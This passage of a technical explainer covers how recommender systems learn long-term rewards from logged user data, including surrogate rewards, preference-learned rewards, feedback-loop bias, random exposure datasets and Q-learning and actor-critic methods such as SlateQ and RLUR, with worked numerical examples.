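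*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows how estimates based on surrogates can be too high. If a customer who receives an investment this month will probably receive another soon, the later investment's benefit is attributed to this month's signals. The same could happen on a platform where users who see a varied feed this week will also see one next week.

### From early signs to ordinary training labels

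Surrogates also depend on how designers measure them, as a study at Pinterest shows. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers asked which actions on the day between these two periods predicted the change.

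When the researchers compared each action with the user's own past totals, more clicking predicted a higher chance of becoming active. But someone who scrolls past 500 posts will click more than someone who sees 50. When the researchers instead compared clicks per post shown with the user's usual rate, more clicking predicted a lower chance of becoming active. Dabbling in many topics also switched from a good sign to a bad one. Saving posts, exploring related posts and engaging deeply with varied topics were good signs under both measures.

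The team built three rewards from these findings. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, giving less weight to later ones. The second is a penalty when a user opens a post, leaves almost at once and does nothing useful afterwards. The third rewards engagement with a post that is unlike any of the user's established interests.

"Model-agnostic" means these rewards work with any ranking model. The team computes them from recorded sessions and uses them as extra labels or weights in ordinary supervised training, without a reinforcement learning algorithm. For the first two rewards, a model learns to predict the label for each candidate post, and the ranking formula adds that prediction to its predictions of immediate actions. An automated search sets the formula's weights, trying to raise retention while holding immediate engagement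 steady. Somebody still has to decide that immediate engagement should not fall, but that decision is easier to defend than a fixed rule for how many clicks a save is worth.

The live tests on the home feed used 1.5% of traffic and lasted three to four weeks. A successful session is one with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
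|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for posts opened and quickly left | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement with new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first reward also raised the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%. These effects are much smaller than Spotify's, and successful sessions partly consist of the kinds of action the rewards encourage. The weekly count is more convincing because people have to return to be counted.

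An earlier version of the penalty treated any post visit shorter than one second as a bad sign for all users. Results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users, the group the team most needed to keep, were engaging less and returning less. The home feed was also drawing activity away from other parts of Pinterest. Half a second was a better threshold for less active users, and the downward trend disappeared when the penalty used separate thresholds.

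The Pinterest team also doubts that surrogates transfer between platforms. Google's list included repeat viewing and time spent on an item, which suit video. On a site where people collect pictures for inspiration, a save or a download is more informative.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

*PrefRec* tries to avoid designing a reward for each recommendation. It is hard to say how much one video contributed to somebody's growing use of an app, but easy to look at two histories and say which shows a user becoming more active. A reward model can learn from such comparisons. It assigns a number r̂ to every recommendation, and its prediction that history 1 is better than history 0 is

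P(1 preferred to 0) = exp(Σ r̂ in history 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ in history 0) + exp(Σ r̂ in history 1)]

When two sequences have equal total predicted reward, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. If one total is higher by 1, that sequence's probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards, r̂, until these probabilities match the recorded preferences. The policy then trains on r̂ as if it were an ordinary reward. Generative recommenders also use learned reward models, which a later section covers.

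The researchers built a dataset from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform and compared 20,000 pairs of histories, each 100 requests long. A script made the comparisons, not people, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. It scored each session from 0 to 5 relative to the user's average and marked the history with the higher total as preferred. For example, a session scores 3 if the user returns after 8 hours instead of the usual 24. The script is a hand-designed reward for sessions, and the model divides that reward among individual recommendations.

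On held-out logs, PrefRec scored 0.423 for session length, compared with 0.350 for the best rival algorithm. The corresponding scores were 1.771 and 1.141 for visit frequency, and 1.379 and 1.064 for a mixture of the two. These are estimates of the average session score under each policy, made by reweighting old data without a live test. The rivals also appear to have trained on the same learned reward. If so, the gains come from how PrefRec trains the policy, and it remains unclear whether a learned reward beats a carefully designed one.

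### Engagement and satisfaction

All of these methods treat continued use as the goal. Critics object that people can keep using something without being glad of it. Two users who open an app every night may leave identical logs, though one enjoys it and the other wishes they could stop. A reward computed from those logs gives both the same score, however well it predicts return visits. (Whether a recommender also changes what people want is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

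Researchers sometimes infer enjoyment from usage, but the inference is shaky. When one change to YouTube's training method increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53% without significantly affecting watch time, Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. Their next change raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, and they counted that as an improvement too. By their earlier reasoning, the drop in videos viewed would suggest that users were enjoying themselves slightly less.

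The reward can also include feedback in which people state an opinion, such as likes, dislikes and requests to hide a post. Pinterest offers some evidence that this feedback can serve as a check on time spent. When Pinterest revised its penalty for quickly abandoned posts, time spent rose and users hid and reported fewer posts, which makes it less likely that the extra time came from content they disliked. But few users give such feedback, and because it concerns single items, it can miss regret about the total time spent.

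Surveys can ask users directly about the time they spent on a platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) proposes external surveys of whether people regret that time or feel they have lost self-control, as a test of whether the platform serves their long-term preferences. Surveys fit well with A/B tests. If the group with the new system reports clearly more regret, the platform can attribute the difference to the system without working out which recommendation caused it.

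Using survey answers as the reward is harder. Most users will never answer, so a model would have to predict their answers from behaviour, and its mistakes would become part of the reward. Regret about a month of use is also as hard to trace to one video as a return visit is. PrefRec's comparisons suggest one possible approach, since its formula would work just as well if users said which of two periods of their own viewing they preferred. None of the live tests described here trained a recommender on survey answers, so they cannot show whether doing so would leave people more satisfied.

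## How the earlier system's choices bias what is learned from its logs

Even with a carefully chosen reward, a recommender that learns from logs depends on what an earlier system chose to show. That system showed items it predicted users would respond well to, so the log is far from a representative sample of what users like. A policy trained on the log without correction partly learns to copy the earlier system.

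### Where the distortions come from

The most basic distortion is exposure bias, the lack of feedback on items the old system did not show. Popularity bias arises because popular items get more exposure and so collect more clicks. Suppose two videos each get clicks from 10% of the people who see them, but the old system showed the first 1,000 times and the second 100 times. The log then holds 100 clicks for the first and 10 for the second, and a model that only counts clicks will rank the first far higher. Some popular items deserve their position, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, describes the difficulty as working out whether an item's popularity came from its quality or from the system.

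Position bias affects items that users did have a chance to see. People click more on items near the top of a list, whatever the items are. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates the effect by multiplying the appeal of the item in position n by n^−0.8. An item in tenth place must then be more than six times as appealing as the item in first place for a user to choose it instead.

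Hidden confounding occurs when something missing from the new model's data influenced both what the old system recommended and how people responded. Suppose half of a service's users watch on televisions and half on phones. The old system offers a documentary to 90% of television users and 10% of phone users, and a comedy clip to everyone else. The log for the new model leaves out the device.

| | Finished by television users | Finished by phone users | Finished overall in the log |
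|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Comedy clip | 70% | 40% | 43% |

The clip does better on both devices, but the documentary looks better in the log overall because the old system showed it mostly to people who finish more of everything. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) uses it to explain how feedback loops distort tests of recommenders. In practice, the hidden cause is often taste. Chaney and colleagues point out that users' preferences shape both their past behaviour, which determines the recommendations, and their response to those recommendations.

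If the old system recorded the probability of each choice it made, importance weighting can remove this error even though the new model has no data on which device people used. This method, which a later section explains, counts a logged choice more heavily if the old system rarely made it. The error remains if engineers have to estimate the probabilities afterwards from data that doesn't include the device.

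Weighting cannot help with items that the old system had no chance of showing, because the logs contain no responses to reweight. *Value-aware Importance Weighting for Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the condition of support, which requires that every action the target policy may select also be possible under the logging policy. Any prediction about an item without support has to come from its resemblance to other items.

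All of these distortions can grow over time, because a deployed model produces the log that trains its successor. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes seven biases in recommenders and argues that this feedback loop intensifies them all.

### What uncorrected training learns

The simplest way to learn from logged rewards is to raise the probability of each logged item in proportion to the reward it earned. To see where this leads, suppose that all users are in the same state, that item a earns a reward of r(a) and that the old system showed it with probability β(a). Averaged over a large log, this kind of training chooses the policy π that maximises

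L = Σ β(a) r(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over all items and the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. The β(a) is there because an item appears in the log as often as the old system showed it.

Adding a little probability to item a raises L at a rate of β(a)r(a)/π(a). At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every item, because otherwise moving some probability from one item to another would raise L further. The rates are equal only when

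π(a) = r(a)β(a) / Σ r(b)β(b)

with the sum again over all items. The new policy therefore recommends each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. Chen and colleagues give this result for the method behind their YouTube recommender when it runs without a correction. It assumes that no reward is negative.

Next-item prediction has the same flaw when the training clicks come from recommendations. Here r(a) is the click rate of item a, and the model learns the item's share of all clicks, which depends on how often the old system showed it.

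Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items, where item i earns a reward of i. The old system favours the worst items, choosing item i with probability β(i) = (11 − i)/55. Multiplying each probability by the item's reward gives i(11 − i)/55. These products add up to 4, so dividing each by 4 gives the new policy, π(i) = i(11 − i)/220.

| Item (and its reward) | Share under the old system | Share under the new policy |
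|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% |

Uncorrected training raises the average reward from 4 to 5.5. Always showing item 10 would raise it to 10, so training achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement. The trained system recommends the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. More data from the same earlier system would not change this, because the derivation already assumes an unlimited log.

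The live YouTube system showed signs of the same distortion. When Chen and colleagues added importance weights to its training, the share of its suggestions from outside the old model's top ranks nearly tripled.

### How a policy can lock itself in

Later rounds depend on how the new policy chooses what to show. Suppose first that it samples each item with the probability it has learned. Its log then contains all ten items, and another round of the same training multiplies each item's share by its reward again. After n rounds, π(i) is proportional to iⁿ(11 − i). The average reward reaches 6.6 after the second round, and item 10 gets more than half of all recommendations after the eleventh. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves more generally that if a policy gives every action some probability, each reward-weighted target raises the odds of the best action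 by at least a fixed factor.

Many recommenders instead show whichever item scores highest. Here items 5 and 6 tie for the top score, so the system shows one of them, say item 5, to everybody. The next log contains only item 5 and its reward of 5. Training on that log gives item 5 a probability of 1, and every later round does the same. The system stays at half the reward it could earn, and its logs contain no evidence of the problem. Importance weighting would have found item 10 in the original log, but it can't do so now because item 10 is missing from the new one.

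A model that predicts each item's reward separately has no β(a) in its formula. From the original log, it would learn that item 10 earns 10. Once the system has locked in, however, the model has to estimate the rewards of nine items that no longer appear in the log. A later section explains how overestimation makes these estimates dangerous, and how methods that avoid such estimates can produce a Matthew effect, in which popular items become even more dominant.

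Real systems fall between these two cases. The log keeps some variety because the system shows several items at once, users have different favourites and new items keep arriving. Simulations can show how far a loop narrows recommendations under more realistic conditions.

### Simulations of the feedback loop

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each run lasted 100 steps, with ten new items added at each step, according to *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that re-implements the experiment. Each user picked one item per step based on its appeal and its place in the list. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that showed items at random and an ideal one based on users' true preferences.

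They measured how much each user's history overlapped with that of the user whom the recommender considered most similar. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers used the overlap under ideal recommendations as the benchmark. When they trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, the overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step after the tenth, the overlap rose above the benchmark for all four common recommenders and kept growing. Users did not get items they liked more as a result, and those who got the least suitable items tended to have the most excess overlap.

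Users' tastes were fixed, so only their consumption became more alike. The recommenders that retrained repeatedly also began with only ten steps of random recommendations instead of 50, so some of the difference could come from that poorer start. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data made users' consumption less alike and gave them items they liked more, which supports the idea that bias in the data was at least partly responsible.

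Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop in which users' interests change. In their simulation, a recommender shows one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item moves the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it moves that interest equally in the opposite direction. They call an interest "degenerate" if it drifts without limit from where it started. They prove that, under mild conditions, the user's interest in any item the system shows forever will degenerate, provided that strong interests tend to grow stronger and strong dislikes tend to deepen.

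With every recommender except a random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. A recommender given the user's exact current interests caused faster drift than two bandit algorithms that learned them from clicks. Correcting the log would not stop this kind of feedback loop, because it arises even when the system has perfect information about the user's interests.

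Adding new items helped limit the drift, but only if the recommender showed them. One bandit algorithm, which always showed unseen items first, stopped the drift when the pool of items grew fairly slowly. The recommender with perfect knowledge caused drift at every growth rate the researchers tried. These results follow from the assumption that clicks strengthen or weaken interests, and the simulation cannot test whether real people behave that way.

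More recent simulations start from real records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two years with eight recommenders, retrained each one every month, and varied the share of users' choices that came from the recommendations, from none to all.

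On the Amazon data, following recommendations usually concentrated sales on fewer products. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, and is 0 if all products sell equally and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all sales. For the recommender with the largest change, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm the changes were much smaller, and one simple recommender that suggests items similar to a user's past choices spread listening more widely than the others.

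The results for individual users are harder to interpret. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied. The 2026 paper revises this. Users who followed more recommendations generally had more varied histories at the end of two years, but within each simulation variety fell from month to month.

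That decline is weak evidence against recommenders, because it followed a similar path however many recommendations people accepted, even when they accepted none. Part of it probably comes from the simulated users. When they chose on their own, 80% of the items they considered were ones that they or other people already consumed often. The rise in concentration on Amazon is better evidence, because it depends on how many recommendations people followed.

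### The loop on live platforms

A field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform suggests that a small intervention can change what a recommender learns. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of short videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. The boost ended for each user as soon as one of the videos appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one recommendation per person. They analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the group with the boost.

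The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in that group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the campaign, which supplied data the recommender had been missing. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it received too little feedback to correct the mistake. With the new feedback, it changed its recommendations.

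Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but why it did so is less certain. After the campaign, celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share, much less than gaming videos, even though the system had supposedly undervalued them. People who stay up later may also want a different mix of videos, so the recommender may have been responding to a change in their habits. Either way, the effects of this small change to the feed lasted for weeks after it ended.

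Feedback loops can also interfere with A/B tests, because both systems in a test often train on the same data. If a new system gets its users to watch newer videos, the old system learns from their responses and starts recommending newer videos too. The test then gives a wrong estimate of how much the two systems would differ if each ran alone. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias", and *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of it in an experiment on a recommender with millions of users.

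### Showing videos at random

The most direct remedy is to show some items at random, so that neither their popularity nor anything the old system knew about the user influences their selection. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a published dataset that Kuaishou collected this way.

For just over two weeks in 2022, a video app sometimes replaced one video in a selected user's recommendation list with one drawn at random from a set of 7,583, without telling the user. The resulting dataset covers the 27,285 people who received at least ten random videos, and records twelve kinds of response to 1,186,059 random recommendations. It also includes 322 million ordinary interactions with 32 million videos. Earlier datasets of this type were much smaller or left out important information. One had 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs, and another had millions of random recommendations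 but only 80 items and no way to follow individual users.

Testing a model on randomly chosen recommendations can show how much its measured accuracy depends on the earlier system's choices. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard collaborative filtering model on a version of KuaiRand. The score was how often the model ranked a video that a user had clicked or properly watched above one that the same user had not, and guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.611 on ordinary recommendations but only 0.562 on random ones, so its advantage over guessing fell by almost half.

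Correcting the ordinary log without good probabilities made the model's predictions worse. A version that used estimated importance weights scored 0.542 on the random videos. Another version, which combined weights with predictions of the missing responses, scored 0.466, worse than guessing.

In KuaiRand, each random video appeared in an otherwise normal feed, so the data show how people respond to a single unexpected video but not how they would respond to weeks of recommendations from a different policy. The dataset also leaves out anyone who received fewer than ten random videos, which skews it towards heavy users. Its videos date from spring 2022, and Gao and colleagues note that videos on the platform go out of date very quickly.

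### Combining ordinary and random data

Zhang and colleagues designed ConAlign for an ongoing version of this experiment, in which Kuaishou inserts a small number of random videos at random positions in users' feeds. These videos provide too little data to train a large recommender from scratch, while ordinary data are plentiful but biased. ConAlign therefore trains two connected neural networks.

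The larger network learns from the ordinary log. A smaller network learns from the responses to random videos. It also receives the larger network's internal summary of each user and video, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the scarce data on random videos. Training on random videos doesn't change the larger network.

During training, the system compares the two networks' errors on each example and moves the smaller network's internal summary towards the larger network's only if the larger network predicts the response better. The app then ranks videos using only the smaller network's scores.

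On KuaiRand, ConAlign scored 0.637 for random videos, compared with 0.562 for the standard model, and did about as well as that model on ordinary recommendations. In a test on song ratings, adding the selective pull raised the smaller network's score on songs that listeners had picked themselves from 0.629 to 0.654, while its score on random songs barely changed, from 0.683 to 0.684.

Zhang and colleagues then tested ConAlign live on 10% of Kuaishou's users.

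| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | +0.069% | +0.01% to +0.13% |
| LT7, Kuaishou's main retention measure | +0.029% | +0.005% to +0.055% |
| Number of topics a user engages with | +0.097% | +0.01% to +0.18% |
| Concentration of the feed on a few topics | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Videos watched to the end | +0.277% | +0.11% to +0.45% |
| Time spent watching | +0.075% | −0.06% to +0.20% |

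The gains are small, and several of the intervals come close to zero. They could still matter at Kuaishou's scale, because 0.069% of 400 million daily users is about 280,000 people. The pattern also fits the theory, since users' interests became broader and more people came back, without a clear change in watch time. But the test compared complete systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the random data and how much from the extra network.

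### When a log does little harm

In the ten-item example, the problem arises because β is uneven. If the old system had shown all ten items equally often, uncorrected training would give each item a probability proportional to its reward. Sampling from that policy would earn an average reward of 7, and always showing the top-scored item would correctly pick item 10.

A log can cover actions less evenly than this if engineers know the probability with which the earlier system chose each one. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that, in a simple bandit problem, a method with importance weights eventually finds the best action if the logging policy keeps trying every action. The probability of the rarest action can shrink towards zero, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of choices so far. Finding the best action can take a long time, because rare choices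 get very large weights, which make the estimates noisy.

Learning from a log also requires that the users, the items and the way people respond stay much the same until the new policy launches. Even random data from last year contain no responses to a video uploaded this morning. Kuaishou therefore runs its random recommendations continuously.

Large platforms rarely meet these conditions in full. Many of the models and rules behind their logs always make the same choice in the same situation, so there is no useful probability to record. Random recommendations fix this only for the items and users they reach. Each video in KuaiRand appeared at random about 156 times on average, enough for a rough idea of its general appeal. But the 1.2 million random recommendations cover less than 0.6% of possible user-video pairs, so a model still has to infer nearly all individual preferences from the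 behaviour of similar people.

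## Learning how much a recommendation is worth: Q-learning and actor-critic methods

One way to avoid copying the earlier system's preferences is to estimate how much each recommendation is worth and choose the item with the highest estimate. This worth is called the Q-value, and it includes rewards that have not yet arrived when the system has to learn.

### Learning from the next estimate

The obvious method is to wait until sessions end and average the returns that followed each recommendation. This is slow and noisy, because the return after one video also depends on every later video. Temporal-difference learning instead updates after each step and uses its own current estimate in place of the rewards still to come. Suppose the system recommends a in state s, receives reward r, reaches state s′ and recommends a′ there. It then makes the update

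Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is a small number that controls how far each step moves the estimate towards the target, r + γQ(s′, a′). This version is called SARSA, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses. It estimates the value of recommendations under the policy that produced the data. Q-learning replaces the next logged recommendation with the best one available:

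Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over all items b. It therefore estimates what a recommendation would be worth if the system chose as well as possible from the next step on, even if the log comes from a worse policy.

In the earlier example, users watch type A items for 10 minutes and stay half the time, and watch type B items for 6 minutes and stay nine times in ten. Suppose the current estimates are 18 minutes for A and 20 for B, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The system shows B, the user watches for 6 minutes and stays, and the system shows A next. The SARSA target is 6 + 0.9 × 18 = 22.2, which raises the estimate for B to 20.22. The Q-learning target is 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24, which raises it to 20.4 instead. If the user had left, both methods would have had a target of 6 and lowered the estimate to 18.6.

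If the old system shows A nine times in ten, SARSA's estimates settle at 18.4 for A and 21.1 for B, while Q-learning's settle at 24.2 and 31.6. SARSA's estimates are lower because they are calculated as if the old system will go on showing mostly A. B's estimate is still higher than A's, so a policy that chooses the item with the higher estimate will switch to B, and SARSA's estimate for B from the new policy's data will then approach 31.6. This cycle of estimating the current system's values, acting on them and collecting new data is called policy improvement.

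Q-learning has to find the best action at every update. That is easy when a system can score items one by one, but not when the action is a list of continuous numbers. Actor-critic methods handle such actions by training two models together. The critic estimates values, and the actor is the policy. After each action, the critic's estimates give the advantage,

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is positive if things went better than the critic expected. If the current state was worth 20 minutes, the user watched for 6 and the next state is worth 18, the advantage is 6 + 16.2 − 20 = 2.2. The actor raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. In some versions the critic instead estimates Q-values, and the actor changes its action in whichever direction the critic predicts will raise them.

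### Why the estimates can run away

These updates converge on the right values if the system keeps a separate entry for every pair of state and item and tries each pair often enough. Real recommenders have far too many states for that, so they use a neural network to estimate Q. Changing the network to correct one estimate also changes others, including those used to compute the targets.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network has one adjustable parameter, w. Its estimates are w for a certain video, 2w for the best follow-up to that video, and always zero for every other item. Neither video earns any reward, so the correct w is 0, but training starts at w = 1. With γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for the first video is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update raises w, which raises the target again. Only data on the follow-up can lower w. With ordinary gradient updates, w shrinks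 to zero if the old system showed the follow-up after the first video more than a fifth of the time, and grows without limit if it did so less often.

The instability comes from a combination of three things: a network that generalises, targets built from its own estimates, and data that another policy collected. Taking the maximum adds a further error, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. (This is worst for items that the log does not cover, a problem for a later section.)

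Delayed rewards make learning harder. If the only reward arrives after the fiftieth request of a session, it reaches the first request through a chain of 49 intermediate estimates, each with its own error. The policy also changes while the system waits for the reward. Kuaishou finds out how soon a user came back only hours or days later, and Cai and colleagues attribute unstable training to the resulting gap between the current policy and the one that collected the data.

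### From single items to slates

Ie and colleagues designed SlateQ to calculate a slate's value from the values of its items. It assumes that a user picks at most one item from a slate, and that the reward and the next state depend only on that item. The first assumption is realistic on YouTube, where people watch one video at a time and the system logs a return to the page as a new step. The second is an approximation, since a thumbnail that a user passes over may still make them curious.

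Under these assumptions, the value of slate A in state s is

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i)

where the sum runs over the items on the slate, P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i, and Q̄(s, i) is the value of the user picking it. A platform that already predicts clicks can use those predictions for P. In the simplest choice model, each item has a certain appeal, and its chance of being picked is its share of the total appeal on the page. The total includes the appeal of picking nothing.

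Suppose picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. Item a has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, while items b and c each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. A slate of a and b is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65. A slate of b and c is worth slightly more, 2/3, because a draws clicks away from items with a higher value. Sorting items by appeal times value would still put a on the page. Ie and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the best slate efficiently, but they used the faster sorting method in their live test.

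In a simulation with slates of three items, where low-quality documents used up a user's limited time faster, ordinary Q-learning treated each slate as a separate action and had 1,140 of them to learn about. It earned an average return of 164.2 per session, compared with 170.7 for a SARSA version of SlateQ and 160.6 for random slates, and took about six times as long to train as SlateQ. In a similar simulation, recommending for immediate engagement earned 166.3 and the best version of SlateQ earned 174.6. The simulation was designed to reward foresight, so these results show that SlateQ can find long-term gains where they exist, but not how large they are on a real platform.

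The live test ran on YouTube's home page for three weeks, with a small share of users. It used SARSA, so it estimated the values of the system already running and used them to improve the policy. The ranking formula had included the predicted immediate engagement with a video, and the researchers replaced this term with predicted engagement over a longer period. They discounted later visits by the time elapsed, because visits to the home page can be far apart. To keep the targets steady, they computed them with a second copy of the network, which they updated only at intervals.

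Engagement time per session was consistently and significantly higher with the new model than with the existing system, although Ie and colleagues plot the increase without giving a number. Both models had the same network structure and inputs, so the gain most likely came from what the new model learned to predict.

### A value estimate beside the next-item predictor

Shopping logs often record what people clicked and bought but not what they saw and ignored. Q-learning then has targets only for the items users chose, and nothing lowers its estimates for the rest. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* reports experiments in which Q-learning alone predicted users' next choices less well than an ordinary recurrent network, even with randomly drawn items added as negative examples.

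Their method, Self-Supervised Q-learning (SQN), therefore keeps the next-item predictor and adds Q-learning to its training. A sequence model such as GRU4Rec or SASRec turns the last ten items into a list of numbers, which serves as the state. Two output layers, known as heads, use this list. The next-item head gives the probability that each item comes next, and the Q head gives each item's Q-value. Training minimises the joint loss

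L = −log p(aₜ) + [rₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, b) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]²

where aₜ is the item the user chose next and p(aₜ) is the probability that the next-item head gave it. Suppose that probability was 10% and the Q head valued the item at 2. The user bought it, for a reward of 5, and the best item in the next state has a value of 2. With γ = 0.5, the loss is 2.3 for the next-item head plus (5 + 1 − 2)² = 16 for the Q head. An error on a purchase can thus dominate training, which helps explain why very large purchase rewards hurt performance.

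The system ranks items using only the next-item head, which limits the damage from poor Q-values. Q-learning still affects recommendations indirectly, because the shared sequence model has to summarise the user's history in a way that helps predict future rewards as well as the next item.

After an initial period of SQN training, the actor-critic variant multiplies the next-item loss for each example by that example's Q-value, so training gives more weight to choices that the critic scores highly. Both versions use double Q-learning, which trains two copies of the network. One copy picks the best next item and the other estimates its value, so an item whose value only one copy overestimates inflates the target less.

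The researchers tested both methods with four sequence models on logs from two shops. Each score below is the percentage of cases in which SASRec's top ten items included the one the user chose next.

| Training method | RC15, purchases | RC15, clicks | RetailRocket, additions to cart | RetailRocket, views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item prediction | 54.2 | 41.6 | 59.2 | 30.9 |
| SQN | 55.1 | 42.6 | 62.0 | 33.0 |
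| Actor-critic variant | 57.0 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 32.1 |

On RC15, the actor-critic variant predicted purchases better and clicks slightly worse, as expected from its weighting. The researchers did not run a live test. A later section covers whether the gains come from planning at all.

### Setting the weights in a ranking formula

A platform can also keep its existing prediction models and use reinforcement learning only to set the weights that combine their scores. The critic then has much less to learn than if it had to estimate the value of millions of items. A poor choice of weights does limited harm, because the top-ranked videos still have to score well on some of the predictions.

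RLUR, the retention system Cai and colleagues built for Kuaishou, works this way and has two critics. The retention critic estimates the discounted time the user will spend away from the app between future visits. The other critic estimates immediate rewards from watch time and interactions such as likes, plus a bonus for unfamiliar user histories to encourage exploration. The actor learns weights that make the predicted time away small and the predicted immediate rewards large. Immediate rewards arrive at every request and tend to go with earlier returns, so they can guide learning before the user returns. Keeping them in a separate critic stops them from outweighing the rare retention signal.

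Return times also vary for reasons unrelated to recommendations, so RLUR divides each user's actual time away by a predicted one. Suppose 60% of all returns happen within 20 hours. A model estimates each user's chance of returning within that time. Multiplying the chance of a later return by 20 hours gives a rough lower bound on the expected time away, which RLUR uses as the prediction. The bound is 5 hours for a user with a 75% chance of returning within 20 hours, and 15 hours for a user with a 25% chance. If both return after 10 hours, the ratio is 2 for the first user, a poor result, and 0.67 for the second, a good one. RLUR caps the ratio at 3 and trains separate policies for more and less active users.

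To keep training stable, RLUR is also meant to give less weight to examples where the current policy differs greatly from the one that collected the data. Cai and colleagues had tried a standard remedy, penalising the policy for departing from logged behaviour, but it either failed to stabilise training or slowed learning too much. In their simulator, these additions cut the average time to return from 1.961 days for the basic version to 1.892 days. TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, averaged 2.009 days, and the researchers left it out of the live test because its training was unstable.

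The live test compared the method with the cross-entropy method, which tries many sets of weights, keeps the best and searches again around them. Cai and colleagues split users at random and followed them for more than 100 days, but they don't state the share of traffic. The gains settled at 0.450% in how often people opened the app, 0.2% in daily active users, 0.053% in next-day retention and 0.063% in seventh-day retention. Cai and colleagues treat gains of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention as statistically significant at this scale.

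These are among the longest live results for a reinforcement learning recommender, but it is hard to tell what caused the gains. They grew slowly for 80 days and then jumped over the next 20, and the paper doesn't explain why. RLUR also adapts its weights to each request, whereas the cross-entropy search finds a fixed set. The Pinterest bandit described earlier improved its feed by adapting weights without optimising for future rewards, so some of RLUR's advantage could also come from adapting its weights.

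### Raising watch time without losing likes and shares

A platform may want to increase watch time without reducing rarer responses such as shares. If one critic learns from the sum of all responses, watch time dominates the sum because every view adds to it. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* instead gives each type of response its own critic and trains policies in two stages. In the live version, one policy first learns to maximise interactions, and a second then learns to maximise watch time while staying close to the first.

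With one secondary goal, the ideal policy in the second stage is

π(a | s) ∝ π₂(a | s) exp[A(s, a) / λ]

where π₂ is the interaction policy, A is the advantage in watch time and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy recommends video 1 with probability 80% and video 2 with 20%, and video 2 has an advantage of 2 minutes while video 1 has none. At λ = 2, the new policy recommends video 2 about 40% of the time. At λ = 0.5 it does so 93% of the time, and at very high λ it stays near 20%.

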